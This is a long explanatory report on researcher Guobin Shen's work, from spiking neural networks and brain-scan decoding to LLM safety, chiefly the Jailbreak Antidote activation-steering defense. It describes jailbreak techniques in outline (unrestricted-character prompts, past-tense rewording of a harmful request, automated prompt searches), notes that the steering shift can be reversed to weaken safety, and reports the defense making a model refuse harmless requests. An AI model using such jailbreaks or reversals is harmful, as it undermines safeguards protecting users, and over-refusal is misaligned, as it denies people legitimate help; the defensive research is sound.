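# Guobin Shen: from spiking neural networks to the safety of large language models

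## Education, laboratory and collaborators

Guobin Shen (申国斌) is an artificial intelligence researcher who did his doctoral work at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) in Beijing, under the brain-inspired AI researcher Zeng Yi (Yi Zeng in Western order). He began with spiking neural networks, which imitate the signalling of biological neurons, and since 2024 he has also published on the safety of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. His safety work is interesting mostly because it intervenes in the model itself, while many other defenses only add instructions to the prompt. In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues make a model safer by changing some of the numbers inside it while it runs. In the later *Safety Instincts*, Shen's team uses a model's own confidence as the reward in training.

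An ordinary artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. A neuron in a spiking neural network (SNN) keeps a running total, the membrane potential, over several time steps and sends a brief pulse, or spike, only when that total crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.4 at every step, a simple version would fire at the third step and then start again. *面向图像识别的多层脉冲神经网络学习算法综述* (2023), a Chinese survey of SNN learning algorithms, says that SNNs are closer to biology than conventional networks and use little power, but that they still trailed deep learning at recognition tasks. Training is a large part of the problem. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, works out how a small change in each weight would change the error, but a spiking neuron's output jumps between 0 and 1 and so has no usable slope.

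A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes its answers one token at a time. Because it can produce dangerous instructions, developers add safety training, in which they show the model refusals of harmful requests, or reward it for refusing, until it declines such requests on its own. This training is imperfect. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone writes to get harmful content out of the model anyway, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel.

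### Education and career

Shen studied communication engineering at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou from September 2017 to June 2021, earning a bachelor's degree and finishing first in a class of 85, according to a CV he updated in October 2025 (Shen, 2025). He did a good deal of hardware work as an undergraduate. In 2019 he won a second prize in the national electronic design contest and was runner-up in the Asia-Pacific round of an aerial robotics competition. dblp's *Guobin Shen*, an author page in a computer science bibliography, also lists a 2020 conference paper on recognizing handwritten digits with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Its authors include a Xiang Chen, who has the same name as Shen's undergraduate adviser, and Jindong Li, apparently the same Li who later designed chips with Shen at CASIA.

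Shen began his doctorate in September 2021 and expected to complete it in June 2026. The Chinese version of his CV lists the subject as pattern recognition and intelligent systems. In 2022 he won a Cell Press prize for papers by Chinese scientists, presumably for his first SNN paper, which appeared that year in the publisher's journal *Patterns*. In autumn 2023 he was a teaching assistant for a course in systems and computational neuroscience. In 2025 he received the President's Scholarship of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which he says goes to about one doctoral student in a hundred.

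The main software project of these years was BrainCog, a framework for building SNNs and simulating brain functions. Shen describes himself as its project lead and says it includes more than 50 SNN algorithms, for functions such as perceptual learning, decision-making and knowledge representation. The accompanying paper, released as a preprint in July 2022 and published in *Patterns* in 2023, lists 19 authors, with Zeng first and Shen fourth. Author order is weak evidence of who wrote the code, so the claim that Shen led the project relies on his own account. He also reports receiving a Cell Press Paper of the Year award for 2023 as "first student author", which is consistent with his place on the BrainCog paper.

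In October 2025 he became an intern at the Hi Lab of Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company known abroad as RedNote. His CV from that month dates the internship from September 2021, when his doctorate started, but this looks like a slip, since his website has the later date. He describes the work in the CV as alignment methods that use human feedback efficiently and automate preference learning. The papers from the internship are about reinforcement learning (RL) more generally, in which a model produces answers and is then adjusted towards those that earn a higher reward. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to keep such training stable. All five authors give Xiaohongshu as their affiliation, including Chenxiao Zhao, who is not the Dongcheng Zhao of CASIA.

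A second paper, *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026), brought the two groups together. Dongcheng Zhao and Jindong Li were affiliated with CASIA, and Shen and four others with Xiaohongshu. The paper starts from self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. The signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the solution in view and its probability without it. On mathematics problems, this signal rewarded words that follow from knowing the answer and penalized words such as "Wait" and "Maybe", which a model uses when it reconsiders its approach. The team therefore trained the model to move away from the informed copy, and added a switch that turns off this part of the training when the copy becomes too certain of every next token.

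Across five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, the reversed method matched GRPO in a tenth to a half of the training steps. GRPO is a common RL method that scores each answer against others to the same problem. The reversed method's final average was 2.1 to 11.5 percentage points higher. Each average comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, which inflates the scores of every method compared. The gains on two programming tests were smaller, at 1.2 and 2.3 points. The experiments tested reasoning, not safety.

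As of May 2026, Shen's website listed him as a fifth-year doctoral student looking for a postdoctoral or industry position for fall 2026. A brief search in English and Chinese found no interviews, talks or essays by him, so this report relies on his papers, CVs and website for his views.

### Zeng's laboratory and the Beijing institute

The Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab at CASIA officially dates from April 2015, though its oldest part, a brain-modelling group, goes back to June 2013. An undated and evidently early description on the lab's website lists three groups. The brain-modelling group wanted to simulate the brain at every scale, from ions and single neurons to whole regions and behaviour, and had built simulations of the mouse hippocampus and part of the cat's visual system. A second group was working towards a machine that could see, hear, handle language and think, and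 a third studied robots and the control of movement. SNNs suit this work because their units signal roughly as neurons do.

Zeng's own aims go further. On the site of the Brain-inspired Cognitive AI Lab, as the group also calls itself, he writes of developing artificial brains for conscious beings with human-level intelligence or more, which would live in a shared society with people. He lists the ethics and governance of AI among his research interests, and CASIA's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance among his affiliations. A student of his who turned to AI safety did not have to leave the supervisor's territory to do it. (Another Yi Zeng, who trained in the United States, also publishes on the safety of language models. The two are easy to confuse in a list of references.)

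The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has been involved in Shen's safety work, alongside Zeng's lab, since at least the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference. The slides Shen and colleagues prepared for that conference list four affiliations in this order: the institute, a Beijing key laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment" (the problem of keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human aims), Zeng's lab, and a Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence. Shen, Dongcheng Zhao, Yiting Dong and Zeng are listed with all four, and Xiang He with only the institute and the lab. Shen's October 2025 CV also links to code and data for two projects from that year under the name Beijing-AISI. Because the same people belong to both, the institute looks more like a second affiliation for Zeng's group, focused on safety, than an outside partner.

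### Collaborators

Shen publishes with a small, stable group of co-authors. His page in ML Anthology, an archive of machine learning papers, lists 14 conference papers from 2023 to 2026. Zeng co-authored all 14 and is listed last on 13, the position that usually goes to the head of the group. Dongcheng Zhao is on 13, Yiting Dong on 7, Xiang He on 5 and Jindong Li on 4. Shen is first author of 7, and Dongcheng Zhao is second author on 6 of those. With so much overlap, people outside the group can't tell which ideas came from whom, so "Shen's work" in practice means work that he led or joined.

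Going by the titles of their papers, the others have fairly distinct specialities. Dongcheng Zhao works on training SNNs and making them stable, and is the only colleague named on nearly all of Shen's papers, including those on safety. Yiting Dong has led papers on event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full frames. One of these papers presents a dataset for recognizing bullying while protecting people's privacy. Dong also led a 2024 paper on attacking language models by overloading them with tasks, so the group has worked on jailbreaks as well as defenses against them. Xiang He works on transferring what a network has learned from still images to event-camera data, and on combining sound with vision. Jindong Li designs hardware, first the FireFly series of FPGA accelerators for SNNs and more recently accelerators that run language models on small devices.

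### The move to language models

The shift in Shen's own subject shows up best in the dates of his preprints, because journals and conferences can lag by years. dblp records these, but its page also mixes in an older Guobin Shen who works on networking and indoor positioning, and who has dozens of papers from before this Shen entered university. Counting only the preprints that Zeng also signed removes the namesake:

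| Year of preprint | SNNs and event cameras | Language models | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2025 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 2026 (January only) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The papers are sorted by title, and a few could fit under either subject. The closest link between the two subjects is one of the twelve papers from 2023, posted that December, which presents a spiking network for language modelling that borrows from astrocytes, the star-shaped support cells of the brain. A paper from April 2024 connected brain recordings to a language model. *StressPrompt*, which compares how stress affects language models and people, followed in September 2024, and *Jailbreak Antidote* in October. Of the eight language-model preprints in 2025, six deal with safety or values and two with hardware.

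Shen continued to publish SNN papers during this time, including two at NeurIPS 2025 and two preprints in January 2026. But the overlap is a little smaller than the publication list suggests. One of the NeurIPS papers, on plasticity in SNNs, had been public as a preprint since August 2023. Shen's last new SNN preprint as first author dates from January 2025, and he is a middle author on the later ones. After that, the papers he led were about language models or the resemblance between AI models and the human brain.

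Other members of the group also moved from spiking networks to language models. Bing Han, whose earlier papers with Shen were about pruning and growing spiking networks, led a 2025 preprint on reducing the risks of fine-tuning language models, and Jindong Li's work on accelerators made the same shift. Shen was also second author, after Ping Wu, of CVC (2025), a large corpus of rules that express Chinese values, built to align language models with those values.

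Shen's descriptions of himself changed along with his papers. The English CV on his site in July 2025 still listed biologically inspired neural networks first and the safety of large models second. By October, he was presenting neuroscience and cognitive science as means of building safe and trustworthy AI. In May 2026, the list of interests on his website began with reinforcement learning for large language models and ended with AI inspired by cognitive science and neuroscience.

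## Spiking neural networks and brain recordings

### Training a neuron that fires or stays silent

The usual unit in a deep spiking network is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose membrane potential leaks away a little at every step. Shen, Zhao and Zeng (2021), in *Backpropagation with Biologically Plausible Spatio-Temporal Adjustment For Training Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, write the potential u like this:

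u[t+1] = λ · (1 − o[t]) · u[t] + I[t]

I[t] is the sum of the incoming spikes, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. The constant λ sets how much of the old potential is kept. The neuron's own output, o[t], is 1 if u[t] was above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so after a spike the factor (1 − o[t]) is 0, which removes the old potential.

The paper sets λ to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.5. Suppose the neuron starts at 0 and receives an input of 0.2 at every step:

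| Step | Potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | no |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.38 | no |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.38 + 0.2 = 0.542 | yes |
| 4 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | no |

With an input of 0.04 this neuron would never fire, because the leak would hold its potential below 0.4.

If training changes a weight slightly so that the input rises from 0.2 to 0.21, the neuron still fires at step 3 and its output over these four steps is the same. The output changes only when the input passes about 0.263, which moves the first spike to step 2. The slope of the output is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along the path from the error back to each weight, so a single zero eliminates the signal used to adjust that weight.

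Training can get around this by using an approximate slope, called the surrogate gradient. *Enabling Spike-Based Backpropagation for Training Deep Neural Network Architectures* also does this. The network still sends real spikes when it runs, and the algorithm replaces the step with a smooth curve around the threshold only when the error travels backwards. A neuron at 0.38 then counts as close to firing, and training can push it up or down.

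In their first paper, published in *Patterns* in 2022, Shen and colleagues let the error pass only through neurons that had fired. They used a slope of 1/u, where u is the neuron's membrane potential, so a spike that barely crossed the threshold gets a larger correction than a strong one. They also added a path that carries part of the error backwards past a spike, where the reset would otherwise cut it off.

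A drawback of the first change is that a neuron that never fires gets no correction. Still, the method reached 92.15% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, against 91.55% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On DVS-Gesture, a set of hand gestures filmed with an event camera, it reached 98.96%, against 97.75% for the best competitor. The networks also differed in design, so the training rule may not account for all of the improvement.

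### Circuits that develop through activity

Deep spiking networks mostly borrow their layout from ordinary deep learning, where signals run forward from one layer to the next. In *Brain-inspired neural circuit evolution for spiking neural networks*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) allow more kinds of wiring. Their networks contain excitatory neurons, which push other neurons towards firing, and inhibitory neurons, which hold them back, and the connections can run backwards as well as forwards. The pattern of these connections evolves, producing circuits that include forward excitation, forward inhibition, feedback inhibition and lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring neurons suppress one another.

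The local learning rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In its usual form, it strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. The rule depends only on when the two neurons fire, not on how well the network does its task. The method, called NeuEvo, therefore combines the rule with a global error signal to update the weights.

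The team tested the evolved networks on image classification and reinforcement learning. It reports state-of-the-art accuracy on CIFAR-10 and three event-camera datasets (DVS-CIFAR10, DVS-Gesture and N-Caltech101). It describes its result on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, only as "advanced", which presumably means that other methods did better. In reinforcement learning, the evolved networks performed comparably to ordinary artificial networks. This is probably the more interesting finding, since spiking networks have usually trailed ordinary ones. Zeng described the study as an idea for research on general brain-inspired intelligence, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Scientists Propose Strategy for Studying Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence* (2023).

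### Do spiking networks save energy?

Biological neurons sometimes fire in rapid bursts. Shen, Zhao and Zeng (2023), in *Exploiting High Performance Spiking Neural Networks with Efficient Spiking Patterns*, imitate this with a neuron that can send 0, 1 or a third value, whose size the network learns. With a single time step, their network reached 95.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best earlier spiking network in the comparison needed six steps to reach 95.55%. Going from one step to six added only 0.38 points, which raises the question of how much spiking networks benefit from multiple time steps.

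But in a network that runs for only one step, a leak or a reset has no effect, because nothing carries over to a later step. Without them, the network looks a lot like an ordinary one with coarse outputs. The paper already argued that an ordinary activation, stored as a string of bits, can carry as much information as a spike train of the same length.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?*, used this to challenge the field's main claim, that spiking networks are efficient. The computer vision conference CVPR selected the final version, *Are Conventional SNNs Really Efficient?*, as a highlight paper in 2024. The paper compares spiking networks with quantized networks, which are ordinary networks that store their numbers with only a few bits to save memory and energy. Earlier studies usually compared spiking networks with unquantized ones.

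An activation of 11 in a 4-bit quantized network is 1011 in binary, or 8 + 2 + 1. To multiply it by a weight w, the hardware can process the bits one at a time, adding 8w, 2w and w. A spiking neuron that runs for four time steps might send the train 1, 0, 1, 1, and the receiving neuron adds w at each of the three steps with a spike. Both networks send four binary values over the connection and process them with much the same circuits, so in this sense T time steps correspond to T bits.

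The two codes correspond in the computation they require, though, and are not equally expressive. Because bits have place value, four of them can represent sixteen levels, while a neuron that only counts each spike equally over four steps can distinguish five (0 to 4). The order of the spikes can carry more information, but a still photograph has no timing for it to reflect.

To measure cost, Shen and colleagues define the Bit Budget of a connection as

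Bit Budget = T × w × s

where T is the number of time steps, w the number of bits per weight and s the number of bits per spike. Multiplying this by the number of operations gives the total arithmetic effort, which they call S-ACE. A second version also multiplies by the firing rate, for neuromorphic chips, on which a silent neuron is supposed to cost almost nothing. On FPGA hardware, the energy per connection rose roughly in line with the Bit Budget.

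SEW-ResNet-34 is a spiking version of a common image-recognition network. It usually has 16-bit weights, 1-bit spikes and 4 time steps, so its budget is 16 × 1 × 4 = 64. With about 3.4 billion operations per step, the total is about 218 billion units, and the network reaches 67.04% accuracy on ImageNet. The quantized version, with 8-bit weights, 8-bit spikes and a single time step, has the same budget (8 × 8 × 1 = 64) and almost the same total, but its accuracy is 70.13%, or 3.1 points higher. Its weights also take half the storage.

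Allowing for silent neurons reduces the computation to 29% of the total in the usual version and 26% in the one-step version. People often treat sparse activity as a special advantage of spiking networks, but activity was slightly sparser in the one-step version, which is barely a spiking network.

In speed tests with 8-bit weights and a bit budget of 32, an FPGA processed 342 to 344 CIFAR-10 images per second, regardless of how the team divided the remaining bits between spikes and time steps. Accuracy rose from 95.45% with four steps of 1-bit spikes to 96.41% with one step of 4-bit spikes.

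Event-camera data are different, because here the input itself unfolds over time. These are the accuracies with 1-bit weights and a constant budget of 16:

| Bits per spike | Time steps | DVS-CIFAR10 | DVS-Gesture | N-Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 79.8% | 96.67% | 79.77% |
| 2 | 8 | 79.3% | 98.48% | 80.00% |
| 4 | 4 | 63.1% | 97.35% | 82.64% |
| 8 | 2 | 43.0% | 96.59% | 80.46% |
| 16 | 1 | 35.8% | 95.45% | 77.47% |

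Time steps clearly matter for DVS-CIFAR10, and a mixture works best on the other two datasets. Oddly, the steepest fall is on a dataset made from still photographs, while the fall is small on the gesture dataset, which records real movement. So the need for time steps doesn't depend only on how much movement is in the scene.

The usual arguments for spiking networks are that they replace multiplications with additions and that their silent neurons save power. Shen's burst paper made the first argument only months before the CVPR paper weakened both, at least for spiking networks that copy the design of ordinary ones. A binary signal takes little computation to process, but the network has to send it several times, and quantized networks have silent units too.

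The paper does not prove that spiking hardware can never be more efficient. The Bit Budget leaves out the energy used to move data to and from memory, which can exceed the energy used for arithmetic. The main tables compare variants of spiking networks and don't include an independently designed quantized network. Some entries are also inconsistent. For example, the size of one network with 2-bit weights is 3.71 million in one row and 7.42 million in another. I trust the accuracy comparisons at equal Bit Budget more than the exact savings.

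Shen and colleagues conclude that the field should pay more attention to neuroscience and stop treating efficiency as an end in itself. Shen next moved in that direction by working with recordings of human brains.

### From brain scans to pictures and sentences

In *Neuro-Vision to Language*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to use brain scans to identify what a person was looking at and describe it in words. Their data come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people looked at thousands of photographs in a functional MRI scanner. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The team used data from the four participants who completed every session.

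Brains differ in size and shape, so many earlier methods flattened each scan into a list of numbers and trained a separate model for each person. Shen's team instead resizes every scan to the same three-dimensional grid, cuts it into small cubes and discards those irrelevant to the task. A transformer, the type of network also used in language models, processes the rest. Training brings its output closer to two descriptions of the photograph. One comes from CLIP, a model that represents the meaning of images and text in a shared space, and the other preserves more of the visual layout.

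A small network then converts the transformer's internal features into the format that a language model uses for words. After training on questions and answers about the photographs, the language model can describe what the person saw. An image generator reconstructs the photograph from this description and the two sets of visual features.

The reconstructions captured the content of the photographs well. One test asks whether a reconstruction is closer to the original photograph than to another one, so guessing gives 50%. With similarity measured by CLIP, the single model for all four people scored 97.5%, and the best earlier method, which used four separate models, scored 95.2%. Without the language model, the score fell to 96.1%. Using only the first of three viewings of each photograph, the system still scored 95.3%, against 91.6% for an earlier system called MindEye. It reproduced individual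 pixels less accurately than MindEye, with a correlation of 0.265 against 0.309. A modern image generator can produce a convincing dog from just the concept of a dog, so a good picture doesn't prove that the scan contained all of its details.

The captioning results are less impressive than the paper suggests. Shen's team claims superior performance on most measures, but a competing system, UMBRAE, scored higher on eight of nine when the dataset's original captions were the reference. The team's scores rose sharply when it instead used reference captions written by another AI model, BLIP2. The change was reasonable because the experimenters had cropped the photographs, so the original captions could mention things that participants never saw. But the team had also used BLIP2 to relabel its data, so its system may have gained partly by learning BLIP2's style. The table also does not rescore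 the competitors with the new captions.

In another experiment, the team located the parts of a scan that the model associated with a concept and set those signals to zero. In the examples shown, the concept then disappeared from the reconstruction. This is good evidence about which signals the model uses, but weaker evidence about where the brain represents the concept. *Jailbreak Antidote* makes a comparable intervention inside a language model.

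### Do better models resemble the brain more?

The same four people's scans reappear in a much larger comparison. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, examined 594 vision models and 36 language models. This is probably an early version of BrainAlign, which Shen's website lists as accepted at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. ("Alignment" here means similarity to brain activity, not agreement with human values.)

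None of the models had been trained to imitate a brain. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received captions. The alignment score, centered kernel alignment, compares how similar a brain region's responses were for each pair of photographs with how similar the model's internal representations were. It is high when the two patterns of similarity match.

Models that performed better on benchmarks also aligned more closely with the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Deeper layers of the vision models aligned more with visual areas. Language models aligned most with limbic regions and the default mode network, which the team connects with abstract and integrative processing.

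In the Pythia family of language models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, alignment levelled off after about 10% of the training text. By then, performance on two language tests had reached only about half of its eventual maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that models may need to develop brain-like representations before they can become more capable.

That goes further than the evidence. Alignment could come first without being necessary, and testing whether it is necessary would mean preventing it and seeing whether performance suffered. Later in training, alignment in the middle layers even fell somewhat. Size may also explain part of the correlation among language models, since larger models tend to score higher on benchmarks, and many of the 36 come from the same few families. The paper acknowledges that its participants passively looked at pictures, which limits what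 the scans can show about language or reasoning. The correlation is still interesting, especially across so many vision models, but it doesn't yet show developers how to build better AI.

### Later work on spiking networks

*Learning the Plasticity* (NeurIPS 2025) continues a theme of the PNAS paper by building a training framework around plasticity, the way connections change with activity. SpikePack (ICCV 2025) is closer to the CVPR paper. It brings together the two main ways of obtaining a spiking network, training one directly and converting a trained ordinary network. Shen says it also explores how spiking and ordinary networks are related.

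## StressPrompt and Jailbreak Antidote: reading and adjusting a model's internal state

### StressPrompt

People tend to perform best under moderate stress and worse when stress is very low or very high, a pattern psychologists call the Yerkes-Dodson law. In *StressPrompt*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in language models. They wrote 100 prompts based on four psychological theories of stress, and 20 people rated each one from 1 (least stressful) to 10. The rounded average became the prompt's stress level. The team then tested seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral families on ten benchmarks, using the prompts as system instructions, which set up a model's role before the user's question.

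Llama-3-8B followed the human pattern on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. It scored 0.04% at level 1, 2.93% at level 6 and 1.07% at level 10. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, its score rose from 27.5% to 56.0% at level 5 and fell only to 53.0% at level 10. Phi-3-mini stayed between 69.8% and 70.1% on MMLU throughout.

Llama's MMLU scores in *StressPrompt* are suspiciously low. The model scored 35.1% with an ordinary prompt, while *Jailbreak Antidote* reports 66.7% for the same model and test. Some of the "stress" effect may therefore come from how the model formatted its answers. The comparison with humans is also weak, because the 20 participants rated prompts but did none of the tasks.

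The team also built a "stress scanner", which finds the direction in which a model's internal numbers vary most across the prompts and scores each prompt by its position along that direction. The signal was clearest at the prompt's last token. *Jailbreak Antidote* uses the same technique on harmful requests and then adjusts the model's internal state.

### Finding and shifting the safety direction

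A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. The last token's hidden state is especially informative because it draws on all the tokens before it, and the model uses it to predict the first word of its answer.

Shen and colleagues first run ordinary benign and harmful prompts through the model and record the last token's hidden state, h, at selected layers. They include no jailbreaks, so the method can't simply learn the attacks it will face later. For each layer they then compute the covariance matrix

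C = (1/n) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

where n is the number of prompts and h̄ the average hidden state. The eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, the direction along which the hidden states spread out most. The team calls it the safety direction, d. Benign prompts should lie towards one end of it and harmful prompts towards the other.

In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, benign and harmful prompts were mixed together, while jailbreaks formed separate clusters, probably because of their unusual wording. In deeper layers, the jailbreaks lay between the benign and the harmful prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request as more benign. They therefore push the hidden state back towards the harmful end, where the model normally refuses.

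Most entries of d are small, so the method uses only the largest k%, measured by absolute value. A mask, m, has a 1 for each of these entries and a 0 for the rest. The new hidden state is

h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and α sets the strength of the push.

Suppose a hidden state has only six numbers and the safety direction is d = (0.80, −0.55, 0.20, 0.10, −0.05, 0.03). Keeping the two entries largest in magnitude gives (0.80, −0.55, 0, 0, 0, 0), and multiplying by α = 2 gives the shift (1.6, −1.1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Adding this shift to a hidden state of (0.3, 0.9, −0.4, 1.2, 0, 0.7) produces (1.9, −0.2, −0.4, 1.2, 0, 0.7). In a real hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the team's usual setting of 5% changes about 205 of them.

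The shift is the same for every prompt, so the team can calculate it in advance. This took 54 seconds for Llama-3-8B and just over five minutes for Llama-3-70B. Applying the shift then takes only a few additions, and the model's running time on ordinary requests stayed within 4% of the original. On jailbreaks it ran faster, because refusals are short.

But the method also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. In one example, the team put a request for an anonymous racist letter about interracial marriage into the past tense, asking how people used to write such letters. The original model answered, but with α at 0.28 it refused. At 0.51 it also refused to write a letter celebrating a colleague's marriage.

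### Results on the models of 2024

The team tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all now old. It combined 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with ten attacks. Five were popular prompts from a jailbreak website, such as instructions to play an unrestricted character. Two rewrote the request in the past or future tense, and the other three came from automated searches for prompts that work.

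The defense success rate (DSR) is the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives no harmful answer. Llama-3-70B graded each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak. An answer graded 9 therefore counted as a successful defense, which raises the DSR of every method, including the baseline with no defense. Llama-3-70B was also one of the nine models tested, so it graded its own answers.

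The team measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary requests. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the defended model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change.

The six rival defenses mostly worked on the prompt, for example by paraphrasing it or adding a reminder to be responsible. SemanticSmoothLLM, which runs several rewordings of a prompt and combines the results, was often the strongest of them:

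| Model | DSR, no defense | DSR, Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate, Jailbreak Antidote | DSR, SemanticSmoothLLM | Win rate, SemanticSmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.2% | 71.8% | 52.0% | 74.5% | 31.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2% | 79.6% | 52.2% | 70.5% | 27.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 29.2% | 71.8% | 52.0% | 74.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3% | 95.5% | 51.6% | 81.9% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9% | 99.4% | 53.0% | 88.1% | 31.8% |
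| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 78.0% | 51.9% | 86.6% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5% | 78.1% | 47.4% | 79.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4% | 100% | 53.5% | 83.9% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7% | 93.9% | 52.8% | 72.3% | 30.4% |

With Jailbreak Antidote, Llama-3-70B blocked every attack and remained as useful as before. On Llama-3.1-8B, SemanticSmoothLLM blocked more attacks than Jailbreak Antidote but made the model much less useful. Jailbreak Antidote's advantage in these tests was that it did well on both scores, which matters because a model can reach a perfect DSR by refusing everything.

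The DSR is also easy to misread because it includes attacks that the undefended model already blocks. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defenses (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses the same name for the relative fall in successful attacks. Shen's team reports a DSR of 78.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, where successful attacks fell from 36.9% to 22.0%. By the survey's definition, the DSR would be 40%. For Llama-3-70B, it would be 100% by either definition.

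Shen and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more because they have more room to represent information about safety. The table only partly supports this. Llama-3-8B reached 99.4% and Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.0%, although they are the same size, so a model's training seems to matter at least as much as its size.

The team also varied α and k. A larger α raised the DSR and lowered the win rate. Changing only 0.5% of the entries did little to improve safety. Choosing the largest entries usually worked better than choosing at random.

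At the same α, shifting all the entries reduced the win rate sharply, while shifting 5% had little effect. This comparison favours the mask, because the full vector is longer and so shifts the state further. Comparing DSRs at equal win rates is fairer, and on Llama-3.1-8B the results for 5% and 100% were then nearly identical. So shifting a small share of the entries is enough to change the model's behaviour, but shifting all of them with a smaller α might preserve usefulness about as well. There is weaker support for the team's conclusion that safety itself is stored in a few places, because principal component analysis favours entries that vary a lot for any reason.

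### Weak points in the evidence

The table contains an obvious error. All eight DSR figures, for the original model and the seven defenses, are identical for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Seven of the eight win rates also match, and the other differs by 0.1 points. The duplicate DSRs appear in version 4 of the preprint, in the conference version and in its appendix. One row is presumably a copy of the other, which would leave results for only eight models. Shen and colleagues also use Qwen-1.5-7B as an example of the method's weaker performance on small, older models, which is risky because its row may belong to Gemma.

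The choice of α may also have helped Jailbreak Antidote in the comparison. The team tuned α separately for each model, trying 20 values, while the rival defenses ran with their original settings. Jailbreak Antidote describes no separate set of prompts for choosing α. If the team used the test prompts, the reported scores partly reflect picking the best of 20 attempts.

A more basic problem is that the first principal component may not correspond to safety. It is the direction in which the hidden states vary most, regardless of which prompts are harmful. Suppose harmful prompts lie at +1 on one axis and an equal number of benign prompts lie at −1, giving a variance of 1. If differences in length spread the same prompts along another axis with a variance of 4, the first component will follow length. Subtracting the average benign hidden state from the average harmful one would avoid this, as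 long as the two groups have similar lengths.

The direction d seems to work in the models where the team checked it most directly. The team plotted how far each token's hidden state lay along d in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen-2-7B, and harmful and benign prompts were clearly separated at the last token. The plots don't include either Gemma model, where the case for the method is weaker.

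The main test used a fixed set of attack prompts that had worked in earlier studies, without adjusting them to the defense. This matters because a real attacker can keep trying until something works. The choice is a little surprising, since Shen had co-authored the attack paper that Dong led in 2024.

An appendix partly fills this gap. The team fixed the defense's settings and let three automated attacks search for new prompts against it:

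| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46% → 83% | 78% → 91% | 67% → 86% |
| Llama-2-13B | 70% → 86% | 85% → 93% | 76% → 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73% → 93% | 89% → 95% | 78% → 91% |

The figures are DSRs without and with Jailbreak Antidote. The defense still helped a lot, but 5% to 9% of attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded, compared with 0.6% in the main test. All three attacks are general-purpose methods, and the test includes no Gemma or Qwen model. Shen and colleagues say that defending against someone who deliberately exploits the adjustment is an open problem, and that the adjustment can be reversed to weaken a model's safety.

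### Later steering defenses

Activation steering means changing a model's hidden states to influence its behaviour. In 2025, two teams proposed new steering defenses and compared them with Jailbreak Antidote. Both teams addressed its use of the same shift for every prompt. Shen and colleagues had suggested adapting α to the context as future work.

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses two directions. (This is Weixiang Zhao, not Shen's colleague Dongcheng Zhao.) One direction isolates refusal by taking the average difference between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. The other isolates harmfulness by taking the average difference between benign and harmful prompts, all of which the model answers. Shen's single direction mixes the two because his harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses. *AdaSteer* uses a prompt's position along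 each direction to set how strongly to push the model towards refusing or answering.

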